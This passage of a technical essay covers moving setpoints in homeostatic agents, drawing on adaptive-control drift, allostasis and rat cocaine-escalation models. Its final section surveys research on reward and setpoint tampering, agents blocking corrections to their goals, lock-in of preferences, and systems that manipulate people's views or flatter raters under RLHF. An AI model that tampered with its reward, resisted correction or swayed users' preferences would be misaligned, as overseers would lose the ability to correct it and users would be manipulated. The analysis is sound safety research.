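Control engineers encountered a closely related problem around 1980. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts, while running. This lets it control a machine whose exact properties the designer does not know. It updates the gains using the difference between the machine's output and that of a reference model, which represents the desired response.

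Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, give a simple example in which the controller should bring an output y to zero. The gain K changes at the rate

dK/dt = γy²

where γ is the speed of adaptation. Since a square is never negative, the gain can only rise. It stops rising if y reaches zero, but a disturbance that keeps y slightly away from zero makes it rise forever.

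In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated a standard adaptive controller running a machine with fast internal dynamics that the controller's design had ignored. These simulations are now known as the Rohrs counterexamples. In one run, the desired output was constant and a sine wave of amplitude 0.5 disturbed the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the controller's gains kept drifting until the controller became unstable. The same happened with a constant disturbance of 3 and a desired output of zero.

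Weaker disturbances only postponed the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time to failure. They concluded that engineers could not rely on the existing algorithms in practice. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, agreed that practitioners had good reason to distrust them, but treated the counterexamples as one of several problems that engineers could explain and avoid.

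Ioannou and Kokotovic's remedy was to add a leakage term, now usually called sigma modification:

dK/dt = γey − σK

where e is the error relative to the reference model and σ is a small positive constant. The leakage term pulls the gain towards zero, just as the anchor pulls the setpoint towards s₀. If a disturbance gave the product ey a constant average m, the gain would level off at γm/σ instead of growing without limit (derived here).

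In one simulation, the error grew without bound when the leakage σ was 0, 0.02 or 0.06 but stayed bounded at 0.08. When the neglected dynamics were slower, or the initial error was 2.5 instead of 1, no positive value of σ kept the error bounded. With no neglected dynamics, leakage itself introduced an error of order √σ. *On tuning leakage for performance-robust adaptive control* (1989) adds that designers have to match the amount of leakage to a machine and environment they do not fully know.

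### Persistent excitation

The other classic remedy is to give the controller persistently exciting signals, which vary enough in every time window of some fixed length to distinguish the effects of all the parameters. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), the gains stay bounded if this variation is large enough relative to the disturbance. Without such variation, a controller can still track its target well, but its gains may not approach their correct values.

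An example in the same survey shows why. The machine follows the rule y' = ay + bu, where u is the control input and the controller does not know a or b. To hold the output at 1, it uses u = −θ₁y + θ₂, which gives

y' = (a − bθ₁)y + bθ₂

While y is 1, only the difference between θ₂ and θ₁ affects the next output. Both gains can therefore rise together without producing any error (derived here), much as the state and setpoint can move together without changing the drive.

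As θ₁ drifts, the factor a − bθ₁ may approach −1, and a small disturbance then makes the output oscillate, which engineers call bursting. The oscillation is harmful, but it also gives the controller the information it lacked while the output was constant. The controller readjusts its gains, and the output settles until the next burst.

The setpoint loop never produces such a warning. The gap between the agent's state and its setpoint shrinks by the same factor at every level, so the loop is as stable at a dangerous level as at a safe one. An adaptive controller measures its error against a fixed reference model, but a homeostatic agent with a learned setpoint measures its error against the setpoint, which is itself drifting.

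Persistent excitation would not help the homeostatic agent either. It works for the controller because the machine has true values of a and b, which a varied signal reveals. Neither h nor s contains any information about which level is safe, so that information has to come from outside the loop. Varying the state only adds disturbance, and doubling the standard deviation of the disturbances doubles the typical drift.

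### Remedies that depend on the error

Engineers still have to deal with parameter drift. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, used an adaptive controller to damp vibrations in a flexible beam. Once the vibration had died down, continued adaptation made the parameters drift and the damping deteriorate. They fixed this by stopping adaptation whenever a moving average of the vibration stayed below a threshold, which preserved the damping in simulations and experiments.

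The rule works because a small vibration means that the controller is working, but a small drive does not show that the setpoint is correct. If a designer applied the same rule to a learned setpoint, learning would stop while the drive was small. This could prevent slow drift, but the setpoint would then change only while the state was far from it, for example during a famine.

Another variant of leakage, e-modification, carries over even less well to learned setpoints. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes it for neural network controllers, where the leakage is proportional to the size of the error. The leakage fades as tracking improves, which avoids much of the bias that constant leakage causes. For a learned setpoint, the anchor's pull would be multiplied by the drive. But the drive also determines how fast a constant disturbance moves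 the setpoint away, so it cancels from the balance, and the setpoint settles α/λ from s₀, or 10 units with the values used above. A weaker disturbance would eventually move the setpoint just as far, but more slowly.

A constant anchor works more reliably in the setpoint loop than leakage does in adaptive control. With the values above, if the state and setpoint start at s₀ and no disturbance is larger than 0.1, the setpoint never moves more than 2 units from s₀, whatever the pattern of disturbances. Ioannou and Kokotovic's guarantee covers only a limited range of starting conditions, because their controller multiplies its gain by the signal it is trying to control, whereas the setpoint loop only adds and subtracts fixed fractions of the gap. An agent whose corrections weaken at low energy would break the assumption that these fractions are fixed, and a smaller k increases the displacement.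 The anchor's value also has to be safe, because the loop holds the setpoint near a bad s₀ as firmly as near a good one.

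## What allostasis and addiction research shows about moving setpoints

The drift in the previous section came from a two-equation model. Setpoints also seem to move in real animals, and the most detailed evidence comes from rats that give themselves cocaine. This section first covers why physiologists came to think that setpoints move and how anyone could tell, then turns to the rats.

### Stability through change

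Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed allostasis in 1988, defining it as achieving stability through change. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, break the original theory into three claims: efficient regulation anticipates needs by learning from past events; the level the body defends can and should change with circumstances; and the brain coordinates the body's responses, trading one need off against another. Under the second claim, someone might maintain a higher blood pressure in a stressful environment than in a calm one, and their body would resist departures from the higher level. According to *Allostasis* (2012), the goal of regulation is survival and reproduction, not constancy, and correcting errors after they occur is too inefficient to be the main method.

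An agent with fixed setpoints can anticipate disturbances and trade hunger off against thirst, so only the claim about changing levels requires a moving setpoint.

Critics doubt that allostasis differs from homeostasis. Sterling (2004), in *Principles of Allostasis*, sums up homeostasis as "stability through constancy", but Ramsay and Woods point out that Cannon chose the prefix "homeo-", meaning similar, over "homo-", meaning same, because he expected regulated variables to vary. Hammel and colleagues put an adjustable setpoint into a model of body temperature in 1963, 25 years before Sterling and Eyer's paper. Ramsay and Woods also cite Carpenter, who considered allostasis a vague cluster of ideas that had always belonged to homeostasis, and Cabanac, who thought it made the subject less clear. The word has also changed its meaning. Sterling and Eyer used it for efficient regulation, while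 many later writers, including those who work on addiction, use it for regulation that does lasting damage. These objections are mostly about whether physiology needs another word, and none of them shows that setpoints stay fixed.

### How to tell that a setpoint has moved

A person's temperature can rise because the room is hot or because they have a fever. In a hot room the body sweats, which opposes the rise, but at the start of a fever it shivers, which adds to it. Ramsay and Woods take this distinction from Gordon, who calls the first kind of change forced and the second regulated. The body's response shows whether its setpoint is above or below its current temperature.

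The test assumes that the body's responses all push the same way, but they don't always. Ramsay and Woods describe experiments in which researchers set off warming and cooling responses at the same time by bringing an animal's spinal cord and hypothalamus to different temperatures. Satinoff concluded in 1978 that temperature control has several separate controllers. If so, "the setpoint" is a summary of their combined effect and may not exist as a quantity anywhere in the body.

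A setpoint can also move without drugs, as it does in the control of blood pressure. The baroreflex steadies blood pressure from one heartbeat to the next. Stretch receptors in the large arteries fire faster when pressure rises, and the brain responds by slowing the heart and relaxing the blood vessels. If pressure stays high for days, the receptors adapt and need a higher pressure to fire at the same rate. The reflex then works around the new level, so in someone with long-standing hypertension it resists a sudden fall towards normal. Physiologists call this resetting. It removes some of the resistance to the rise in pressure but usually isn't what started the rise.

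Resetting can happen without any change to the brain's target. Suppose the receptors come to under-report pressure by b, so that the brain receives h − b. The error it acts on is

s − (h − b) = (s + b) − h

which is the error of an accurate sensor with a setpoint raised by b (derived here). If the target is 120 and the receptors read 40 too low, the reflex defends 160. An artificial agent whose sensors recalibrate themselves to recent readings would therefore have a learned setpoint even if its designer had fixed the number in the reward function.

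Researchers disagree about whether body weight has a setpoint at all. Ramsay and Woods think the body probably regulates fat, or something closely related to it. They cite Collier's rats, which changed the timing, size and number of their meals to suit whatever schedule he imposed and still kept a stable weight. Dieters also tend to get hungrier and regain what they lost. But a settling point would bring the weight back too. Someone who always eats 2,500 kilocalories a day and burns 25 per kilogram of body weight will settle at 100 kg, and if illness takes them down to 90 kg, they will drift back up because a lighter body burns less (derived here). If their habits change and they eat 2,750 kilocalories a day, they will settle at 110 kg instead.

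Average weight has risen sharply in many countries within a few decades. Defenders of a setpoint can explain this by saying that the setpoint rose too, which may be true, but a setpoint that can follow weight anywhere predicts very little. Gordon's test is more useful because the two theories make different predictions about appetite. In the settling example, the person at 90 kg is no hungrier than before, whereas a person at that weight with a setpoint of 100 kg should be hungrier. Dieters' increased hunger is therefore better evidence for a setpoint than their regained weight is.

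### Addiction as a shift in the baseline of mood

George Koob and Michel Le Moal applied allostasis to the hedonic baseline, which is how good or bad a drug user feels when sober. They built on Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory, in which every strong feeling sets off an opposing one. In *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, Koob (2013) describes the pleasure of the drug as the a-process. It begins soon after a dose, is stronger after larger doses, and weakens with tolerance. The unpleasant b-process that opposes it starts late, builds and fades slowly, and grows with repeated use. If the user takes another dose before the b-process has faded, they start from a lower mood than last time. Koob calls the result an allostatic state, a chronic departure from the normal operating level.

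He attributes the b-process to reward circuits responding less to the drug and stress circuits becoming more active. In support, he reports that blocking corticotropin-releasing factor, a stress-related peptide, stops compulsive-like drug taking in animals with long daily access. Kaplan and Thompson (2023), in *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence*, argue that opponent processes alone describe the loss of control in addiction but don't explain why it tends to get worse, and that the shifting baseline does. Levy, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, describe this change as people taking the drug first to "feel high" and later to "feel normal".

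Manfredi, Liu and Steele (2026), in *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders*, recently wrote the theory as a control system. Mood is e = a − b. Leaving out a short delay, the simplest version of their b-process is

τ db/dt = Ka − b

where τ sets how slowly b responds and K is its strength. When they repeated a stimulus before b had recovered, mood drifted downwards over days, as in Koob's account. With a stronger and slower b-process, ordinary events were enough to produce a long decline like that of severe depression. Manfredi and colleagues chose the parameters to reproduce typical illness patterns and did not fit them to patients, so the simulations show that the mechanism could work, not that it does.

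The equation makes b a running average of a, multiplied by K. So b is a learned setpoint in different notation, and mood is the gap between the stimulus and what the agent has become used to (derived here). Suppose a drug has a strength of 1 and is present for a quarter of the day, and b changes slowly. With K = 1, b settles at 0.25, and mood is +0.75 on the drug, −0.25 off it and zero on average. With K = 2, b settles at 0.5 and average mood is −0.25. In both cases b stops drifting, and it falls back if the drug use stops. For baseline mood to keep falling, K has to grow with use or the doses have to get larger.

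### One hour a day and six hours a day

Doses do get larger, at least under some conditions. In experiments that Serge Ahmed and Koob published in 1998 and 1999, rats pressed a lever to inject themselves with cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day took a low, stable amount. Rats with six hours increased their intake over days and eventually took 200% more than the one-hour group, according to *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017).

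Longer sessions would raise total intake anyway, so intake in the first hour is a better comparison. *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity*, a later rat study, reports that first-hour intake rose over time in the long-access rats and stayed level in the short-access ones. Many other laboratories have found the same escalation, and Keramati and colleagues say that only a small minority of experiments have not.

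Other evidence suggests that the baseline moved. Researchers can implant an electrode in a rat's reward circuitry and find the weakest stimulation the rat will work for. A rise in this threshold means that the rat has become less sensitive to reward. *The dark side of emotion* describes an experiment in which thresholds rose steadily in rats given six hours of access to cocaine per session, but not in rats given one hour. The thresholds started to rise before intake did, and they had not returned to normal by the start of each new session. This order fits Koob's account better than the reverse, in which heavier use comes first and dulls the reward system. However, the thresholds measure sensitivity to electrical stimulation, not a setpoint for cocaine.

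### A setpoint that rises with every dose

Keramati and colleagues, who included Ahmed, explained the escalation with homeostatic reinforcement learning. Their simulated rat regulates an internal state that cocaine raises. They suggest that this state corresponds to the activity of certain dopamine-sensitive neurons. The model works as follows:

1. An infusion raises the internal state within seconds, and the state falls again as the body eliminates the drug.
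2. The agent predicts how much an infusion would reduce its drive and presses the lever if this outweighs the effort.
3. Each infusion also raises the setpoint slightly, and a larger dose raises it more.
4. Without cocaine, the setpoint slowly falls.
5. The setpoint cannot leave a fixed range. In the simulations, its normal level is 100, which is also the floor, and its fully escalated level is 200.

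At the start of a session the state is 0, far below the setpoint, so the agent presses as fast as it can until it reaches the setpoint, then takes occasional doses to stay there. Real rats show the same initial burst and steady rhythm. Because the body eliminates cocaine faster at higher concentrations, a higher setpoint takes more infusions per hour to maintain. If elimination is proportional to concentration, raising the setpoint from 100 to 200 doubles the rate (derived here). If the model is taken literally, the setpoint would have to triple to produce the 200% increase seen in the rats.

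In the simulation, 3 hours of access a day is the critical amount. The setpoint rises during those 3 hours and falls by the same amount in the other 21. With less access it recovers completely every day, and with more it climbs. Keramati and colleagues compare this threshold with the minimum session length for escalation that Wee and colleagues found in an experiment.

A linear simplification (derived here) shows how this works. Let the setpoint rise by 1 unit per hour of access and fall at a constant rate the rest of the time. For 3 hours of rise to balance 21 hours of recovery, recovery must run at one seventh of a unit per hour. With T hours of access a day, the daily change is

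T − (24 − T)/7 = (8/7)(T − 3)

| Daily access | Rise | Possible recovery | Net change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.4 | −3.4, until it reaches the floor |
| 1 hour | 1 | 3.3 | −2.3, until it reaches the floor |
| 3 hours | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 6 | 2.6 | +3.4, until it reaches the ceiling |
| 12 hours | 12 | 1.7 | +10.3, until it reaches the ceiling |

If a rat's setpoint starts at its minimum and the rat gets one hour of drug access a day, the setpoint returns to the minimum seven hours after the session ends. With six hours a day, the setpoint rises from one day to the next, because each session begins before the previous rise has worn off. Abstinence then lowers the setpoint exactly as fast as the six-hour days raised it. Cutting access to one hour a day also lowers it, but takes 50% longer than abstinence.

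The setpoint recovers slightly too fast in the simplified linear version. Keramati and colleagues simulated 25 days of six-hour access, then 20 days of one hour a day, and then one hour every five days. In the linear version, the setpoint reaches its floor about 33 days after the six-hour sessions end, but in their simulation it was still above normal after five weeks.

Keramati and colleagues predict that on a schedule of exactly three hours, a rat's setpoint would stay where it was, whether normal or escalated. Like the setpoint that drifts without an anchor, this one has no level between its bounds to which it tends to return.

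An anchor would behave differently, because its pull grows as the setpoint moves further from normal. If the setpoint recovered this way between sessions, it would settle at a different stable level for each amount of access. Six hours would hold it nearly eight times as far above normal as one hour, but no threshold would separate them (derived here). The sharp threshold therefore depends on the kind of recovery the model assumes, and the evidence for such a threshold is mixed. Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, gave 37 rats ten two-hour sessions, and intake was higher in every later session than in the first. Some of this increase may come from the rats learning what the lever does, whereas the simulated rats in the 2017 model had learned the task in advance.

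### How well the model has been tested

Keramati and colleagues used one set of parameter values for all their simulations, which makes it harder to attribute the fit to parameter tuning. By comparison, Levy and colleagues' model, which also has a moving reward setpoint, contains 21 time-dependent processes, and they acknowledge that the data may not determine its parameters.

Data have matched two of the model's new predictions. Rats differ in the smallest dose they will work for, called the critical dose, and in their maximum infusion rate across doses. If these differences come from different setpoints, rats with a lower critical dose should have a higher maximum rate, because a higher setpoint makes smaller doses worth pressing for and takes more infusions to maintain. With the squared drive, doubling the setpoint roughly halves the smallest dose worth a given small effort (derived here).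 Existing data from 17 rats showed this inverse correlation (p < 0.01), but it could also arise if some rats liked cocaine more for reasons unrelated to a setpoint.

The other prediction is that an unannounced cut in the dose causes a burst of presses. Suppose the setpoint is 100 and a dose adds 10. To stay as close to the setpoint as possible, the agent should wait until its state falls to 95, so that the dose takes it to 105. If the dose shrinks to 1.25, the next press takes it only to 96.25, and it has to press several times quickly to catch up (derived here). In earlier models the animal presses as soon as its state falls below the setpoint, so it has no shortfall to make up and no burst should follow. Keramati and colleagues cut the dose from 1 mg to 0.125 mg halfway through a two-hour session in 21 rats. The first two intervals between infusions after the cut were significantly shorter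 than the later ones, as their model predicted.

This is good evidence that rats regulate their cocaine level around some target. But the test takes place within one session, so we can learn little from it about whether the target moves. The correlation doesn't show movement either, because it compares different rats.

A prediction about relapse is a better test of the moving setpoint. In the simulation, an escalated agent spends ten days with a lever that does nothing, while the experimenter injects cocaine to prompt pressing. The agent stops pressing because it no longer expects cocaine to follow, but its setpoint is still high. When the lever works again, the agent relearns the connection in less than an hour and returns to its escalated intake within a single six-hour session. Keramati and colleagues had not tested this prediction in rats. If it is right, a behaviour can stop without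 the setpoint behind it being restored.

The model also requires the animal to have a deficit before it first tries cocaine, because an agent already at its setpoint would get no reward from the dose. Since most laboratory rats do learn to take cocaine, Keramati and colleagues have to assume that most of them start out deprived, perhaps because their cages are dull. They cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats in a large, enriched colony drank much less morphine than rats living alone. The explanation is plausible but hard to check because, as they admit, the only objective measure of the deficit is drug taking.

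### Habits, wanting and craving

Habit-based theories hold that addicts do not pursue a target level. Instead, repeated reward stamps in drug taking, which then persists regardless of need. Keramati and colleagues argue that habits adjust too slowly to produce the steady rhythm seen in rats. A habitual agent would keep pressing the lever after it had passed the setpoint, until it learned that cocaine was now unpleasant, and would then stay away long after it needed more, so it would alternate between bursts of pressing and long pauses. This argument counts against a pure habit account of drug taking during a session, but less against habits in drug seeking, which has no such rhythm. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, reviews evidence that people with addictions retain a good deal of goal-directed control, which also counts against a pure habit account.

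Another rival, incentive sensitization, holds that drug cues become increasingly attractive even as the drug gives less pleasure. Ramborger and colleagues compared this with tolerance. They measured tolerance by how much a rat's movement after a test injection had declined since the start, and wanting by how active the rat was and how often it approached the lever's location before a session. Early wanting predicted intake and tolerance did not, although the less eager rats had caught up by the end of the six-hour phase. This is a problem for theories that use tolerance measured by movement to stand for the setpoint. It is less of a problem for Keramati and colleagues, because their setpoint concerns reward and a rat with a high setpoint should also be restless before a session. Ramborger and colleagues list a shifted baseline among the possible explanations.

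Craving during abstinence is harder to reconcile with the model. Manu describes a 2001 study by Grimm and colleagues in which rats sought cocaine more intensely the longer they had gone without it. In the 2017 model the setpoint falls during abstinence, so the drive for cocaine should fall too. Keramati and colleagues mention research in which intake went down after abstinence while craving went up. A falling setpoint can explain the lower intake but not the stronger craving. Cocaine seeking must also depend on something else, such as memory or cues, so its strength is a poor guide to the setpoint's level.

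### Which results apply to artificial agents

Software doesn't wear out the way a receptor does, so an artificial agent's setpoint will rise with use only if its designer or its training provides a rule that makes it rise. The three-hour threshold comes from one simulation of rats on cocaine, but the arithmetic behind it is more general. If a robot's target charge rises by 1 point for every hour at the dock and falls by a seventh of a point for every hour away, docking for more than three hours a day will eventually raise the target to its maximum (derived here). In the experiments, people decided how long the rats had access to cocaine. A robot that chooses when to dock could cross the threshold on its own, especially if a higher target keeps it there longer.

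A higher setpoint may not increase an artificial agent's ongoing consumption as it does in rats. Rats whose cocaine intake has escalated need more of the drug every hour because the body eliminates a larger amount at higher concentrations. A battery that drains at a constant rate needs the same amount of energy per day at 90% charge as at 50%, so raising its setpoint takes only one extra charge (derived here). An agent whose stock decays in proportion to its size, such as one managing a warehouse of perishable food, would need more resupply at a higher setpoint, as the rats do.

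Bounds on a setpoint also work in designed agents, with the same weakness. In the cocaine model, the ceiling stops the escalation at 200, but an agent with six hours of access then stays there. A designer who relies on a ceiling should therefore choose one at which the agent could safely remain permanently.

Physiologists can only infer a setpoint from behaviour, but if an agent stores its setpoint as a number, the designer can read it directly and reset it without waiting weeks for recovery. If the target exists only in the weights of a trained policy, the designer has to use something like Gordon's test, moving the internal state up or down and seeing which way the agent pushes it.

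## How a moving setpoint changes what the agent is rewarded for

When a setpoint moves, the drive changes even if the internal state does not. The designer has to decide whether the reward should include these changes, and each choice gives the agent a different incentive.

Let h and s be the state and setpoint before a step, and h' and s' their values after it. The agent acts first, and then the setpoint moves. A designer can score the step

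- by the setpoint in force when the agent acted: r = |s − h| − |s − h'|
- with the setpoint's move counted: r = |s − h| − |s' − h'|
- by today's setpoint S, which the agent applies to every future step of its plan: r = |S − h| − |S − h'|

If the setpoint never moves, all of these are the same. The table shows the undiscounted total that each gives for some simple sequences of events. (All calculations about setpoints in this section are derived here.)

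| Events | Setpoint in force | Move counted | Today's setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and setpoint start at 10. The setpoint rises to 12, the state follows, the setpoint returns to 10, the state follows | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| The state stays at 2 while the setpoint falls from 10 to 2 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| State and setpoint start at 10. The setpoint falls to 8 and the state follows | +2 | 0 | −2 |

### Scoring by the setpoint in force

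This may look like the natural choice, because the agent earns reward only for changes in its own state. But consider the loop from 10 to 12 and back. The setpoint's rise opens a gap of 2, and the agent earns 2 by closing it. The setpoint's return opens another gap of 2, and closing that earns 2 more. Everything is back where it began and the agent has earned 4, because the reward leaves out the two moves that opened the gaps. In general,

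total = D(start) − D(end) + drive created by setpoint moves − drive removed by them

The total therefore no longer has a ceiling. An agent that closes a new gap of 2 at every step has a return of 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9, even if it started with no drive. A heating system with this reward would get more reward in a household that keeps turning the dial up and down than in one that leaves it alone. It would therefore have an incentive to get people to turn the dial if it could, for instance by heating the rooms unevenly.

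*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot with a similar incentive. Its job is to hand out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert, and it later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Its best policy is to give everyone a wristband, including teenagers. This earns an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

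The loop yields reward only if the setpoint moves away from the state. A setpoint that just follows the state, such as a running average, always narrows the gap between them, so the agent's total reward cannot exceed D(start). Following the state can even reduce the reward available to the agent. If the setpoint falls from 10 to 6 while a hungry agent at 2 is looking for food, filling up yields a reward of 4 instead of 8.

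Adding an anchor to a running average does not make it exploitable. The anchor can pull the setpoint away from the state, but only after something has moved the setpoint off the anchor, and the agent loses at least as much reward during that move as it gains during the return. Its total reward can exceed D(start) by at most the setpoint's initial distance from the anchor. The setpoint becomes exploitable when it also responds to something else, such as a stress signal, a person's requests or, in the cocaine model, each dose of the drug.

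### Counting the setpoint's move

If the reward includes the setpoint's moves, the agent earns −2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 0 over the loop, and the total is again D(start) − D(end). Work on reward shaping explains why this works. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that, without further assumptions about the task, an added reward may lead the agent to a worse policy unless it is a difference in potential. The paper traces some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that were not.

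Their theorem covers potentials that stay fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to potentials that change while the agent learns. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(x', t') − Φ(x, t)

where Φ is the potential, x is the state the agent leaves, t is the time at which it arrived there, and x' and t' are the next state and arrival time. The later potentials cancel as before, so the shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, Φ(x₀, t₀). Some researchers had thought that an agent could not settle on a policy until the potential stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it can, and demonstrated this with random potentials that never settle. A moving potential can still affect which actions the agent tries along the way.

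The cancellation requires the agent to leave each state at the potential it had on arrival. Scoring each step by the setpoint in force at the time breaks this rule, because the setpoint moves between the agent's arrival and its next action. Including the setpoint's move in the reward satisfies the rule. The agent's only motivation is then the small penalty for being away from the setpoint, as with a fixed setpoint, but now the agent can also reduce that penalty by moving the setpoint.

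An agent rewarded for shrinking the gap between its energy and its setpoint can earn reward by getting the setpoint to move toward its current energy, which is called setpoint tampering. Suppose its energy is 2, the setpoint is 10, and the setpoint moves half the remaining distance at each step. The gap shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, so the agent earns 4, then 2, then 1. Its total reward approaches 8 while its energy stays at 2. If the setpoint is a running average of its energy, the agent only has to sit still. After five steps the gap is 0.25, so reaching food would earn at most 0.25, and any penalty for walking there that exceeds 0.25 would make the net reward negative.

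*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved an extreme version of this result. It considered a "hedonistic" agent, which can rewrite its own goal and scores each future situation by the goal it will have at the time. The agent's best policy is to adopt a goal that gives every situation the highest possible score. For a homeostatic agent, the equivalent is a setpoint that always matches the current state.

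### Judging the future by today's setpoint

An agent that evaluates its plans by its current setpoint gains nothing from the loop or from tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this current-reward-function optimisation and credits the idea to Schmidhuber. In the paper's model, a parameter Θ determines the reward for each state, and both the user and the agent may be able to change it. A standard agent's reward at each step depends on the parameter in force at that step, so the agent may have a reason to tamper with the parameter. A current-reward-function agent planning at time k instead scores all later states with Θₖ, the parameter in force at time k.

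Such an agent can have a reason to block updates. Suppose the state and setpoint are both 10 and a designer is about to lower the setpoint to 8. After the update, the agent will let its energy fall to 8, which is a loss of 2 measured against the current setpoint. An agent that foresees this and does not discount future losses would accept any loss below 2 to prevent the update. The incentive is the same whether the update corrects a mistake or introduces one, so the agent also has a reason to protect a good setpoint from drift.

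*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) found that an agent that judges changes by its present goal will not choose to alter that goal, provided it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a stronger result without that condition. If the agent correctly predicts the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current goal, every change it makes will be harmless by that goal. They note that such an agent will resist correction if its initial goal is wrong, and will have an incentive to stop learning if it is supposed to learn its goal.

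Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that such an agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. This assumes that the reward function doesn't directly affect the world or carry information about what will happen next, and that the reward at each moment depends only on the state at that moment. A setpoint adjusted by a stress signal probably violates the assumption about information, because the setpoint's level helps predict the future food supply. The agent could then have other reasons to interfere with the setpoint.

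Armstrong and O'Rourke propose giving the agent a compensatory reward when its reward function changes. This reward equals the most the agent could have earned from then on under the old function, minus what it expects to earn under the new one. They prove that the agent then acts optimally for the old function until the change and for the new one afterwards. In the example, the agent at 10 had nothing more to gain under the old setpoint and will earn 2 by falling to 8, so the compensatory reward is −2. Its total is zero either way, so it has no reason to prevent the update.

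Counting the setpoint's move gives exactly this compensation if the agent could have closed the old gap with no penalty and no discounting. Otherwise the amounts differ. Suppose an agent at 2 with a setpoint of 10 could find enough food to reach 10, but only through effort that carries a penalty of 3. If its setpoint falls to 2, the right compensation is 5, but counting the move gives 8, and the extra 3 is the agent's incentive to tamper with its setpoint.

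The designer therefore has to know what the agent could have earned, which may be hard to estimate. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the arrangement is unstable, because the agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the compensation.

### When the agent can change what people want

The same problem arises when a system tries to satisfy people whose preferences it can influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general formalism for it, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It consists of states x, actions a, a set of reward parameters θ, and a reward function R_θ for each parameter. A single transition rule,

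T(x', θ' | x, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state and the next parameter together, so an action can change both. For a homeostatic agent, θ is the setpoint.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the reward if θ evolves differently under it than under a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if all its best policies influence the reward. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ that could arise. The designer then has to choose which θ to use to score each step.

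The paper compares eight objectives that a system could optimize. One of them, real-time reward, scores each step by the reward parameters θ at that moment. For drive-reduction rewards, this means scoring each step by the current setpoint. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. By his original preferences the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy under real-time reward is always to expose him.

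Initial reward uses the first θ throughout. A system with this objective leaves Bob alone if he starts without conspiracy beliefs, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and it corresponds to an agent blocking changes to its setpoint. They note that regularly relearning Bob's preferences might not help, since he would ask for more of the same.

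Final reward scores everything the agent did by the last θ. A homeostatic agent at 10 could push its setpoint up to 20, follow it there and earn a reward of 10 under the new setpoint. Carroll and colleagues liken this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's judgements. Because people rate a response after reading it, a model may learn to sway their judgement by flattering them or hiding information. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that this reward also shifts when developers retrain the reward model as the chatbot's behaviour changes.

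A theorem by Carroll and colleagues applies to an agent that can switch irreversibly from one reward function to another. If the agent can earn a higher average real-time reward after the switch than it ever could before, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough. Suppose an agent receives a penalty equal to its drive at every step, and its food supply can sustain an energy level of at most 8. With a setpoint of 10, the penalty is 2 per step forever, and with a setpoint of 8 it can be zero. Over a long enough undiscounted horizon, the benefit of lowering the setpoint outweighs any one-off penalty for doing so.

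Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement immediately and damages trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon has more reason to use it. In the tampering example, half the gap closes in the first step, so even an agent that plans only one step ahead would tamper.

The most cautious of the eight objectives, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable θ. From the acceptable policies, it picks one for which no alternative scores higher under one θ without scoring lower under another. Consider an agent at energy 5 whose setpoint might end up at 8 or 12. It may eat until its energy is anywhere from 8 to 11, because those levels score at least as well as 5 under both setpoints. If it is already at 10, any change scores worse under one of the setpoints,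 so it has to stay there.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only policy that qualifies. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies that robustness makes alignment trivial unless a designer also says how to evaluate changes in preferences, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. The standard for an energy setpoint could be as simple as a range of levels that keep the agent safe, but a designer may have no acceptable standard for a person's political beliefs.

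### Ignoring the influence

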